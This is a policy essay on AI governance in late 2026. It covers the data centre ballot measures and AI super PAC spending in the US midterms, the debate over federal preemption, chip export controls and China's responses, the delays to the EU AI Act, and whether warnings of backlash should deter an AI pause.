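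On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports 41 contests, of which opponents of data centres won 40. Other trackers count up to 46. The counts were made at different times and probably used different criteria, since one of the 41 measures concerned battery storage in Kansas. In every count, opponents of data centres won almost everywhere. The best-known exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

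Voters seem to have done much of this themselves. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. One activist group claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Olson's theory can explain why residents near a proposed site organise, but it is weaker at explaining why opposition has spread so far. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose institute polled the state, said in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that attitudes hardly differed between cities, suburbs and farming areas. By contrast, the anger in Ontario faded within a few kilometres of a turbine.

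The opposition has slowed construction very little so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 local bans, which have delayed only three developments with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Bans passed in November could matter more for later projects, but developers could avoid some of them by building smaller data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest ones face delays, and those towns' bans would still allow sites at the lower end of that range.

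Companies have also made concessions. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need.

### How much did each side spend?

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they cover different committees, races and dates. For example, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* repeats TechCrunch's figure for Leading the Future's spending on primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives Sledge's figure for the super PAC's spending on the general election up to a week before the vote.

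| Amount | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries | UA.News |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries | Sledge |
| $7.4 million | Leading the Future, general election to 26 October | Bot Mutiny |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election, reported after the vote | Stan |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
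| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole election cycle | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First, whole cycle, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

The $7.4 million and $10 million figures are consistent if Leading the Future spent a few million dollars more in the last week. Adding $10 million to its spending on primaries gives about $37 million, $17 million less than its total spending. Part of the difference went to state races, including more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. The rest may include spending on other state races and general advertising.

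The two networks' own totals add up to $117 million, above the $79 million that a tracker counted for House and Senate seats. The tracker's figure leaves out state races and may also leave out some of what Public First includes in its total.

Small differences between spending totals for the Bores race probably have a similar cause. The figures of $8.1 million and $15 million add up to $23.1 million, but Sledge gives $21.3 million, based on campaign finance records. In South Carolina's Senate race, the highest total for the Republican Darline Graham is $4.8 million, which includes spending by Leading the Future's Republican arm and a newer committee closely linked to the network. Lower totals seem to leave out some of that spending.

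These sums are small beside what technology billionaires gave elsewhere. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, mostly to help Republicans.

### What the election results can and can't show

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom ten (59 per cent) won. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85 per cent) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures.

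These rates mostly reflect which races each group chose. Leading the Future put much of its general election money into safe seats, where its candidates would almost certainly have won without it. Suppose, for illustration, that every candidate in a safe seat has a 98 per cent chance of winning and every candidate in a contested seat has a 25 per cent chance, whoever backs them. If Leading the Future backed 40 safe candidates and 8 contested ones, it could expect

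40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 ≈ 41 winners.

If Public First backed 8 safe candidates and 9 contested ones, it could expect

8 × 0.98 + 9 × 0.25 ≈ 10 winners.

Both groups would match their real records without having changed a single result.

Donors also want access to the winners, and a candidate in a safe seat may take a lobbyist's call after the election even if the money made no difference to the result. But some of the winners Leading the Future supported have already disappointed it. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after taking its help, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

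Public First helped to elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had both tried to regulate AI in their own states. Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law. The industry defeated Wiener's bill in 2024, and in 2026 he won a seat in Congress, which decides whether federal law will preempt state AI laws.

The election was also a landslide for the Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In such a year, anything more common among Republicans than Democrats will look like a reason for losing. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favoured AI. But if 85 per cent of all Republicans in close races had such records, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers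 to have them by chance. To show that the records mattered, Newsweek would need to compare the losers with Republicans who survived in similar seats. It also reports two out of five defeated senators as 60 per cent, apparently because it counts Graham as a third senator based on her donations.

In a tally that Stan cites, most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever side of the AI fight had backed them. If voters had mainly been punishing friends of the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. There were too few races to settle the matter, but the pattern suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

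Graham's defeat is the industry's most embarrassing loss. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have hurt her, but Democrats also won in other places where they had long been weak, such as Texas, so her loss alone doesn't show that it did.

Post-election polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polls in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision. Mills reports that a Republican pollster, Brent Buchanan, found that only 1 per cent named AI as what drove their vote. Both findings can be true, because a voter who is asked about data centres alone can call them a major factor, and may say the same about prices, corruption and Trump. Asked to pick one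 reason, the same voter may name prices.

Neither question shows how anyone would have voted if AI had not been an issue. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centres could sincerely call them a crucial factor, but would have voted Democratic anyway. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 per cent, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence, but it is still a correlation, because anger about electricity bills might have turned people against both data centres and the party in power. Durkin also warned against attributing candidates' defeats directly to data centres, because voters associate data centres with the cost of living.

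Researchers could get better evidence by repeating Stokes's comparison of precincts with data centres in place of wind turbines. The comparison would be harder than in Ontario, because companies may choose towns whose politicians welcome them. It would also miss any anger that has spread evenly across a state, as Durkin's polling suggests it has in Ohio.

The ballot measures don't have this problem, because people voted directly on data centres. Voters could restrict data centres and choose a Republican on the same day. The measures are therefore strong evidence of what people in those towns wanted, though we can learn little from them about why Democrats won Congress.

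### The case for one rule and the case for fifty

The industry's best argument for preemption is that one model serves the whole country. If states define AI differently or make conflicting demands, companies may be unable to comply with every state's rules. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that small businesses suffer most from such conflicts, and that some might withdraw from states with difficult rules.

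The complaint in his example is fair, but the main House bill would not fix the problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would preempt state safety rules for developers of the largest models but leave states free to pass laws protecting children. Few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they would gain little from that preemption.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, assuming that faster AI adoption would make the economy grow. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is therefore weak evidence that state laws cost that much.

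States reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Fiefia, who took part in the same debate, called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test rules before Congress copies them. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He particularly dislikes freezing state laws for a fixed period, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

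Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. The freeze drew a protest letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states, who feared that companies would use even a limited clause to challenge other laws in court. That fear is reasonable, because courts would have to decide how far a ban on new duties for "developers" extends. But states can also abuse their freedom. If one large state writes a bad rule for every model sold there, people in the other 49 may have to live with it without having had a vote.

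### Preemption after the election

The FRONTIER Act came out of that June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would require developers to publish how they manage risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. In return, states could not impose new duties on them in those three areas.

Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a very different bargain, called floor preemption, on 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the election. Federal law would override only weaker state laws. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. This would protect the public in states with weak laws, but give companies much less of the uniformity they wanted. It may also be hard to apply, because a state law might require faster reports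 but cover fewer incidents, and somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall.

Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. The election probably made this possible, since Democrats will control the House from January, even if voters chose them entirely because of prices.

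Democrats can't pass the new version alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so their 56 senators would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and up to 290 members of the House. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election. The rule helps his side because blocking a law takes far fewer votes than passing one. At the debate on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

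A stalemate in Congress suits Butler and Fiefia better than Schruers because it leaves state laws in force, although the Justice Department can still sue over them. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, so the number of state AI laws will probably keep growing.

Congress was meanwhile moving to speed up the building of data centres. On 20 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to hasten approvals for projects on federal land, including data centres and renewable energy, with 14 Democrats in favour. Voters had rejected data centres in dozens of towns less than three weeks earlier, but the results did not deter those Democrats from backing the bill. Senators may have voted for it because of the renewable energy or the promise of lower prices. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) reports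 that the House began debating the bill on 1 December, over objections from environmental groups and several Native American tribes.

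## How have governments and firms abroad responded to AI controls?

A foreign government can respond to AI controls by building its own version of a restricted product or by withholding something the other country needs. China has done both since the United States cut off its supply of advanced chips in 2022. In fights over AI rules within the United States, the opposing sides mostly have to win over the same legislators, judges and voters. Opposition to the EU's AI Act was more like these domestic fights, and came mainly from companies that wanted legislators to change it.

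### What the United States controls

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the best ones come from the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful of these chips or the equipment to make them. It wanted to keep them from the Chinese military, and it refused most applications. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set the broader aim of keeping as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

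The department rates a chip by multiplying the operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

more than three times the main limit of 4,800. At first the rules covered a chip only if it also had a very fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the altered chips in China until the department closed the gap in October 2023.

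### Stockpiling and renting abroad

Chinese companies expected the rules to tighten, so they bought what they could while it was legal. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's biggest internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's altered chips.

The controls also led Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips legally in data centres abroad, and smugglers to bring others into China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22 per cent. The figure for smuggled chips is especially uncertain because nobody can count them directly.

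On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to chips with a combined rating above 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. The rule covers chips already installed, and Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that companies already renting out more than the limit have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers. The department also required licences for shipping advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia, the main hub for Chinese renters.

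The first reactions suggest that Chinese companies needed the rented chips. Moonshot AI, which develops the chatbot Kimi, gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia, and its competitor Zhipu AI may have to delay its next model until 2027, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. If China lost all of its rented computing power, it would have to expand the remaining 76 per cent by about a third to compensate. The loss will probably be smaller, because the rule exempts some commercial uses, such as social media, and the department may not enforce it strictly.

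### Chips made in China

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and a year later it made self-sufficiency in chips part of its Made in China 2025 plan. The fund's third and largest round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

The leading Chinese producer is Huawei. Its Ascend 910C performs about four-fifths as many calculations a second as an H200, which is itself two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Quantity is the bigger problem, because the controls on equipment limit how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make. Estimates of output vary widely:

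- Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher, partly because they included chips that Huawei assembled from parts made in Taiwan and obtained through intermediaries.
- Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.
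- Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. On his figures, Huawei was growing but Nvidia was growing faster.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips had cornered the Chinese market. But companies there had few alternatives, and they still want American chips when they can get them. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that the rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

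### What blacklisting costs American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines an older form of export control. The US government keeps blacklists of foreign companies that American firms may not supply with certain technology without a licence. The study compares American firms whose Chinese customers were added to these lists with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers.

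In the 20 days after a listing, the affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in value, and the 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion. Over the next three years their revenue was 8.6 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and they employed 6.6 per cent fewer people. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also dropped Chinese customers who weren't on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass the goods on.

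The estimates of lost revenue and jobs may be a little too high for a typical supplier, because the researchers left out 17 cases in which a customer's first blacklisting wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. Including those cases gave similar but less precise results. The share price figures cover blacklistings between 2010 and 2022, so they don't measure the cost of the October 2022 chip rules.

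The blacklisted Chinese firms adapted more easily. They lost American suppliers but found enough new Chinese ones to keep the total number of suppliers about the same, and foreign firms that already supplied them sold them more. But this doesn't show that they got equally good products, because a company that replaces Nvidia with a maker of slower chips still has the same number of suppliers.

Olson's theory predicts that firms facing such large losses will lobby. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for months that keeping American chips out of China would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included independent testing, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments at half the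 quantity sent to American customers.

### The chips Beijing kept out

China's government then blocked most of the H200s itself. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, South China Morning Post). That month, Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the government wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training models but still aimed for self-sufficiency.

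By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing was holding back more computing power than Huawei planned to produce in 910C chips all year. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs, which would equal about 480,000 H200s.

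But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion. The stockpile may be smaller than the sources said, or Nvidia may not yet have counted all of it as sold. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason.

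Beijing has an obvious motive for keeping American chips out. Huawei needs customers to fund its next designs and write software for its chips, and many of them would buy from Nvidia if they could. Chinese AI companies bear the cost. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. Both governments' restrictions helped push the price up, so the increase isn't a measure of how much damage the American ones did.

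### Retaliation with minerals

On 3 December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened the chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in chips and military equipment. China makes 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ban was clearly a response to the controls, but it didn't get them lifted.

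China first restricted exports of rare earths, another group of minerals, in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, as the chronology in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) shows. People often treat China's rare earth restrictions as retaliation for the chip controls too, but the link to export controls is stronger for the much wider restrictions of October 2025. China announced those ten days after the United States extended its blacklists to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm.

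In late October 2025 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce. The next month China suspended its October restrictions and most of the December 2024 ban, and the United States suspended the extension of its blacklists, which was a setback for American controls. Tariffs were part of the same bargain, so it is impossible to say how much China's mineral restrictions alone influenced the American decision.

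Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the United States restricted the renting of chips in November 2026. A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January 2027, though it still bars exports of the minerals to the American military. China may prefer threatening a ban to imposing one, because a long ban would make it worthwhile for other countries to produce the minerals. American officials are already urging them to do so.

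### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics, including Huang, think the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them, so Huawei had few customers until the controls removed its main competitor. As this argument predicts, the blacklisted firms in Crosignani and colleagues' study turned to Chinese suppliers. A ban on CFCs similarly made substitutes profitable.

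Supporters of the controls reply that China has been funding self-reliance since 2014 and would have limited imports anyway, as its treatment of the H200 chip suggests. They add that the controls left Chinese AI companies short of computing power. But Beijing may be refusing American chips such as the H200 because it has learned that Washington can cut off the supply.

Both sides can be right, because they are partly talking about different periods. Here are some invented figures for China's AI computing power:

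| | With controls | Without controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 3: Chinese chips | 15 | 5 |
| Year 3: foreign chips | 35 | 95 |
| **Year 3: total** | **50** | **100** |
| Year 10: Chinese chips | 450 | 200 |
| Year 10: foreign chips | 50 | 250 |
| **Year 10: total** | **500** | **450** |

In year 3 the controls have tripled Chinese production but halved China's computing power. By year 10 they have left China slightly better off. Someone who expects the most important AI advances within five years might accept that trade-off, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades probably wouldn't.

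To tell which pattern is closer to the truth, researchers would need to estimate how Chinese production would have grown without the controls. They could compare AI chips with simpler chips that China also subsidises but the United States doesn't restrict. If production of AI chips sped up much more than production of simpler chips after 2022, the controls probably helped cause it. The comparison would have to account for earlier shocks, such as the US blacklisting of Huawei in 2019. Researchers would also need a reliable count of all the computing power that Chinese companies use, including rented and smuggled chips.

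The new restriction on renting is a smaller test. If Chinese companies delay their models while Huawei produces no more than it had already planned, the restriction will have deprived China of computing power without speeding up its chip industry. If Huawei soon exceeds its plans by about as much computing power as China lost, the critics will have a strong case. So far, there is stronger evidence that the controls have deprived China of computing power than that they sped up its chip industry, though they may well have done both.

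### Pressure on the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Their developers must manage the risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the systems. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

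Pressure to weaken the law grew after legislators adopted it. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Meta refused to sign a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said there would be no pause. But on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems.

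The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have started. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it was the first formal amendment to the act. It gives developers another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit. AI in many products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, gets an extra year, until 2 August 2028.

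### Backlash or unfinished standards?

In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) blames lobbying by big technology companies, resistance from EU member states and American trade pressure for diluting the act. The opinion piece doesn't document this claim, but the order of events is consistent with it, since the Commission refused a delay in July and proposed one in November.

But the law also wasn't ready to apply. The act sets general requirements and leaves the details to technical standards. For example, it requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and a standard would specify how to test that. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards in 2025 but did not. Companies worried about the August 2026 date because they lacked standards and guidelines, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The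 Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. They appeared in draft at about the same time as the amending law, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Without the delay, some companies would have had to start complying before the Commission had settled whether the duties applied to them.

The choice of which duties to postpone also suggests that the missing standards mattered. The rules for general-purpose models fall mainly on large American companies, so if American pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have postponed those first. Instead, it left them in place and delayed the duties that relied on unfinished standards. The European companies had wanted a two-year delay for both sets of rules and got a delay of 16 months or less for one.

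The missing standards can't explain all of the changes. The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start once the standards and guidelines were ready, and no later than the new dates. The European Parliament and national governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but let companies keep the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. The amending law also eased requirements for some categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and unfinished standards don't obviously explain that change.

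The EU would probably have had to delay these duties even without lobbying, but the lobbying may have lengthened the delay and led to other concessions. If legislators postpone the duties again in 2027 after the standards are finished, that will be much stronger evidence of a backlash.

### What stayed in force and what was new

The amending law left in place every rule that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. The act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how these models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model developers for violations. Companies also had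 to start meeting the act's transparency duties that month, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, according to the law firm Cobalt.

The amending law also added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Early in 2026, while legislators were working on the amendment, sexualised images of real people made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, had caused a scandal. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the new law also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement. Companies had wanted legislators to reopen the act, but they could not control what else legislators changed.

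### A rival state and a regulated firm

A company that dislikes the EU's AI Act can lobby, sue or keep its product out of Europe. Leaving means giving up a large market, so most companies try persuasion, and legislators can set terms in return. China, by contrast, could subsidise Huawei and ban mineral exports without Washington's agreement.

Concessions also do less to satisfy China's government than to satisfy companies. A company that wants lower costs or more time benefits as soon as legislators grant them. China's government wants to stop depending on the United States, and permission to buy H200 chips doesn't help with that, because Washington could withdraw it. So when the United States eased its controls, China didn't give up on its own chips. Without the controls, China might have been less determined to replace American chips, but it would also have had more of them.

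Few countries could do what China has done. Malaysia also faces new American controls, but it has no company like Nvidia and no near-monopoly on gallium, so it mostly has to negotiate, as a regulated company does. Companies sometimes have a powerful state behind them, however. American firms that dislike EU rules can ask their government to threaten tariffs, which puts much more pressure on European legislators than an open letter does.

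## How much should the risk of backlash count in deciding whether to act?

A government learns little from being warned that an attempt to steer a technology will backfire, because people say this about nearly every reform, including many that go on to work. Some attempts do backfire, as when Germans rushed to buy gas boilers before the heating law took effect.

### Objections that fit any reform

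In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Albert Hirschman collected two centuries of attacks on reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state, and found three recurring claims. Critics said a reform would produce the opposite of what its supporters wanted (perversity), change nothing important (futility), or endanger an earlier achievement such as individual liberty (jeopardy). Critics of the AI licence can easily argue all three by saying that it will drive research to more reckless countries, that firms will find a way round it, and that it will end the freedom to do science.

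Opponents can always claim that a reform will backfire, which suits them because they rarely want to attack its aim. Hirschman (1988) explains in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* that critics usually face a public that approves of the aim, so they endorse it, sincerely or not, and argue that the reform will defeat it. Hardly anyone says that AI should be unsafe. It is much easier to say that safety rules will make AI less safe, and nobody can check that claim until the rules are in force.

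Acting on a claim that a policy makes the problem worse can cause a backlash too. Critics of England's Poor Laws argued that relief encouraged idleness and so created more poverty. In 1834 Parliament accepted this argument and made the workhouse the only source of help, with conditions harsh enough to deter people from asking. Demonstrations and riots followed, and officials never fully applied the law in the north of England.

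Hirschman accepted that perverse effects happen but thought them much rarer than people claim. A side effect usually cancels only part of a policy's benefit. His example was that drivers who wear seat belts may take more risks, and most later studies agree with him that this cancels only part of the safety gain. Some policies also give people little to exploit, since nobody blinds himself to qualify for a disability pension. And governments that change policy in small steps can notice a perverse effect and correct it. This last reason is less reassuring for AI, because some mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, can't be undone.

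Hirschman had checked one such claim himself. In 1936 Colombia passed a law meant to turn tenant farmers into landowners. According to most local accounts, it did the reverse, because landowners evicted their tenants before the tenants could claim anything. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that the law had achieved several useful things and that commentators had repeated the story without checking it.

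*The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds that people on both the left and the right use the same objections against newer reforms. Evidence sometimes supports these objections, but they are often speculation. That is a reason to ask critics exactly how a backlash would happen and where it has happened before, rather than ignore them.

Hirschman thought that reformers had clichés of their own. They assume that all good reforms help each other, that disaster will follow unless everyone acts immediately, or that history is on their side. Campaigners who warn of AI catastrophe are prone to the second assumption, and people who call AI progress inevitable are prone to the third. Hirschman advised examining the risks of acting as closely as the risks of not acting, and remembering that nobody can know either for certain.

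### Policy timidity

In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, Patashnik (2022) warns that the threat of backlash alone can make politicians timid and discourage them from solving shared problems. But he adds that ignoring the risk can stop a policy from passing or surviving.

It is hard to tell when legislators are too timid about backlash, because nobody protests against a bill that is never introduced. This gives an industry a reason to seem like a more dangerous political opponent than it is. If a super PAC defeats one well-known legislator, a hundred others may quietly drop their own bills without the PAC spending anything against them. They might be wrong about their own chances, but dropping the bills prevents them from finding out.

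Holding back for fear of backlash can do harm. The Supreme Court received warnings of a backlash before it ruled on same-sex marriage. If the justices had waited, couples in many states would have remained unable to marry, and Bishin and colleagues looked for the feared turn in public opinion and didn't find it.

### Did *Roe v. Wade* create its own opposition?

Lawyers who urge courts to go slowly often cite *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. The legal historian Michael Klarman developed the general argument, known as the backlash thesis, in the 1990s. His main example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. He argued that the ruling desegregated few southern schools in its first decade but radicalised white southern politicians, whose violent treatment of civil rights protesters then won northern support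 for civil rights laws.

Klarman and others told a similar story about *Roe*. In their view, the justices went further than the public was ready to go, cut short reform that was already under way in state legislatures, and so created a powerful movement against abortion. The lesson seemed to be that reformers should move gradually and persuade legislators first.

In 2011 the journalist Linda Greenhouse and the law professor Reva Siegel checked this story against the dates and found that the political conflict over abortion began before the 1973 ruling. The Catholic Church had been organising against abortion reform since the late 1960s, when states began to relax their laws. New York legalised abortion in 1970, and two years later its legislature voted to reverse the decision, but the governor vetoed the repeal. In 1972 President Nixon's strategists were using abortion to win over Catholic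 Democrats, and that November voters in Michigan rejected a proposal to legalise it.

Other parts of the supposed backlash came late. Conservative evangelical Protestants didn't take up the cause in large numbers until the late 1970s, and the parties in Congress took several more years to divide clearly over it. Greenhouse and Siegel think the parties' search for new voters explains this better than anger at the justices.

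Even given these dates, *Roe* may have provoked some of the backlash. Without it, the early opponents might have stayed scattered among the states, and Staggenborg describes them building a national movement after the ruling. But the dates do undermine the advice to go through legislatures, because New York had done that and met the same opponents. If the gradual route would have led to much the same fight, taking it would have delayed legal abortion and gained little.

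### Would a pause move AI development elsewhere?

People who want to pause AI development also have to compare a pause that might backfire with what would happen without one. In September 2023, six months after the open letter calling for a pause, a group of researchers and campaigners debated the idea online. Nearly all of them took the danger of AI seriously, but they disagreed about whether pausing would help.

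Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the most detailed case that an AI pause would backfire. She distinguished the pause its supporters would design from the one governments would adopt, which she expected to have loopholes and cover only some countries. Her argument consists of separate predictions rather than a general warning that intervention backfires, and events since then provide evidence on most of them.

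She expected some countries to refuse to pause, because they could gain so much by carrying on. She thought companies in the pausing countries would secretly rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would join foreign laboratories, and foreign governments would spend more in the hope of catching up.

Whether such displacement makes a pause harmful depends on how reckless the other developers are. In an invented example, 100 large training runs take place each year, 80 of them in countries that then pause. Of those 80, 30 move abroad and 50 stop, so the world total falls from 100 to 50. If a run abroad is twice as risky as one at home, total risk falls from

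80 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 120

to 50 × 2 = 100. But if a run abroad is three times as risky, it rises from 140 to 150, even though the number of runs has halved.

The American chip controls are the best evidence so far. They displaced a lot of activity, as Belrose would have predicted, but still left Chinese companies short of computing power. The controls can't show whether the activity moved to more careless developers, because they targeted a rival and did not restrain American companies.

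Anthropic said in 2026 that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A company that doesn't want to stop has an interest in making this argument, though the argument may still be right.

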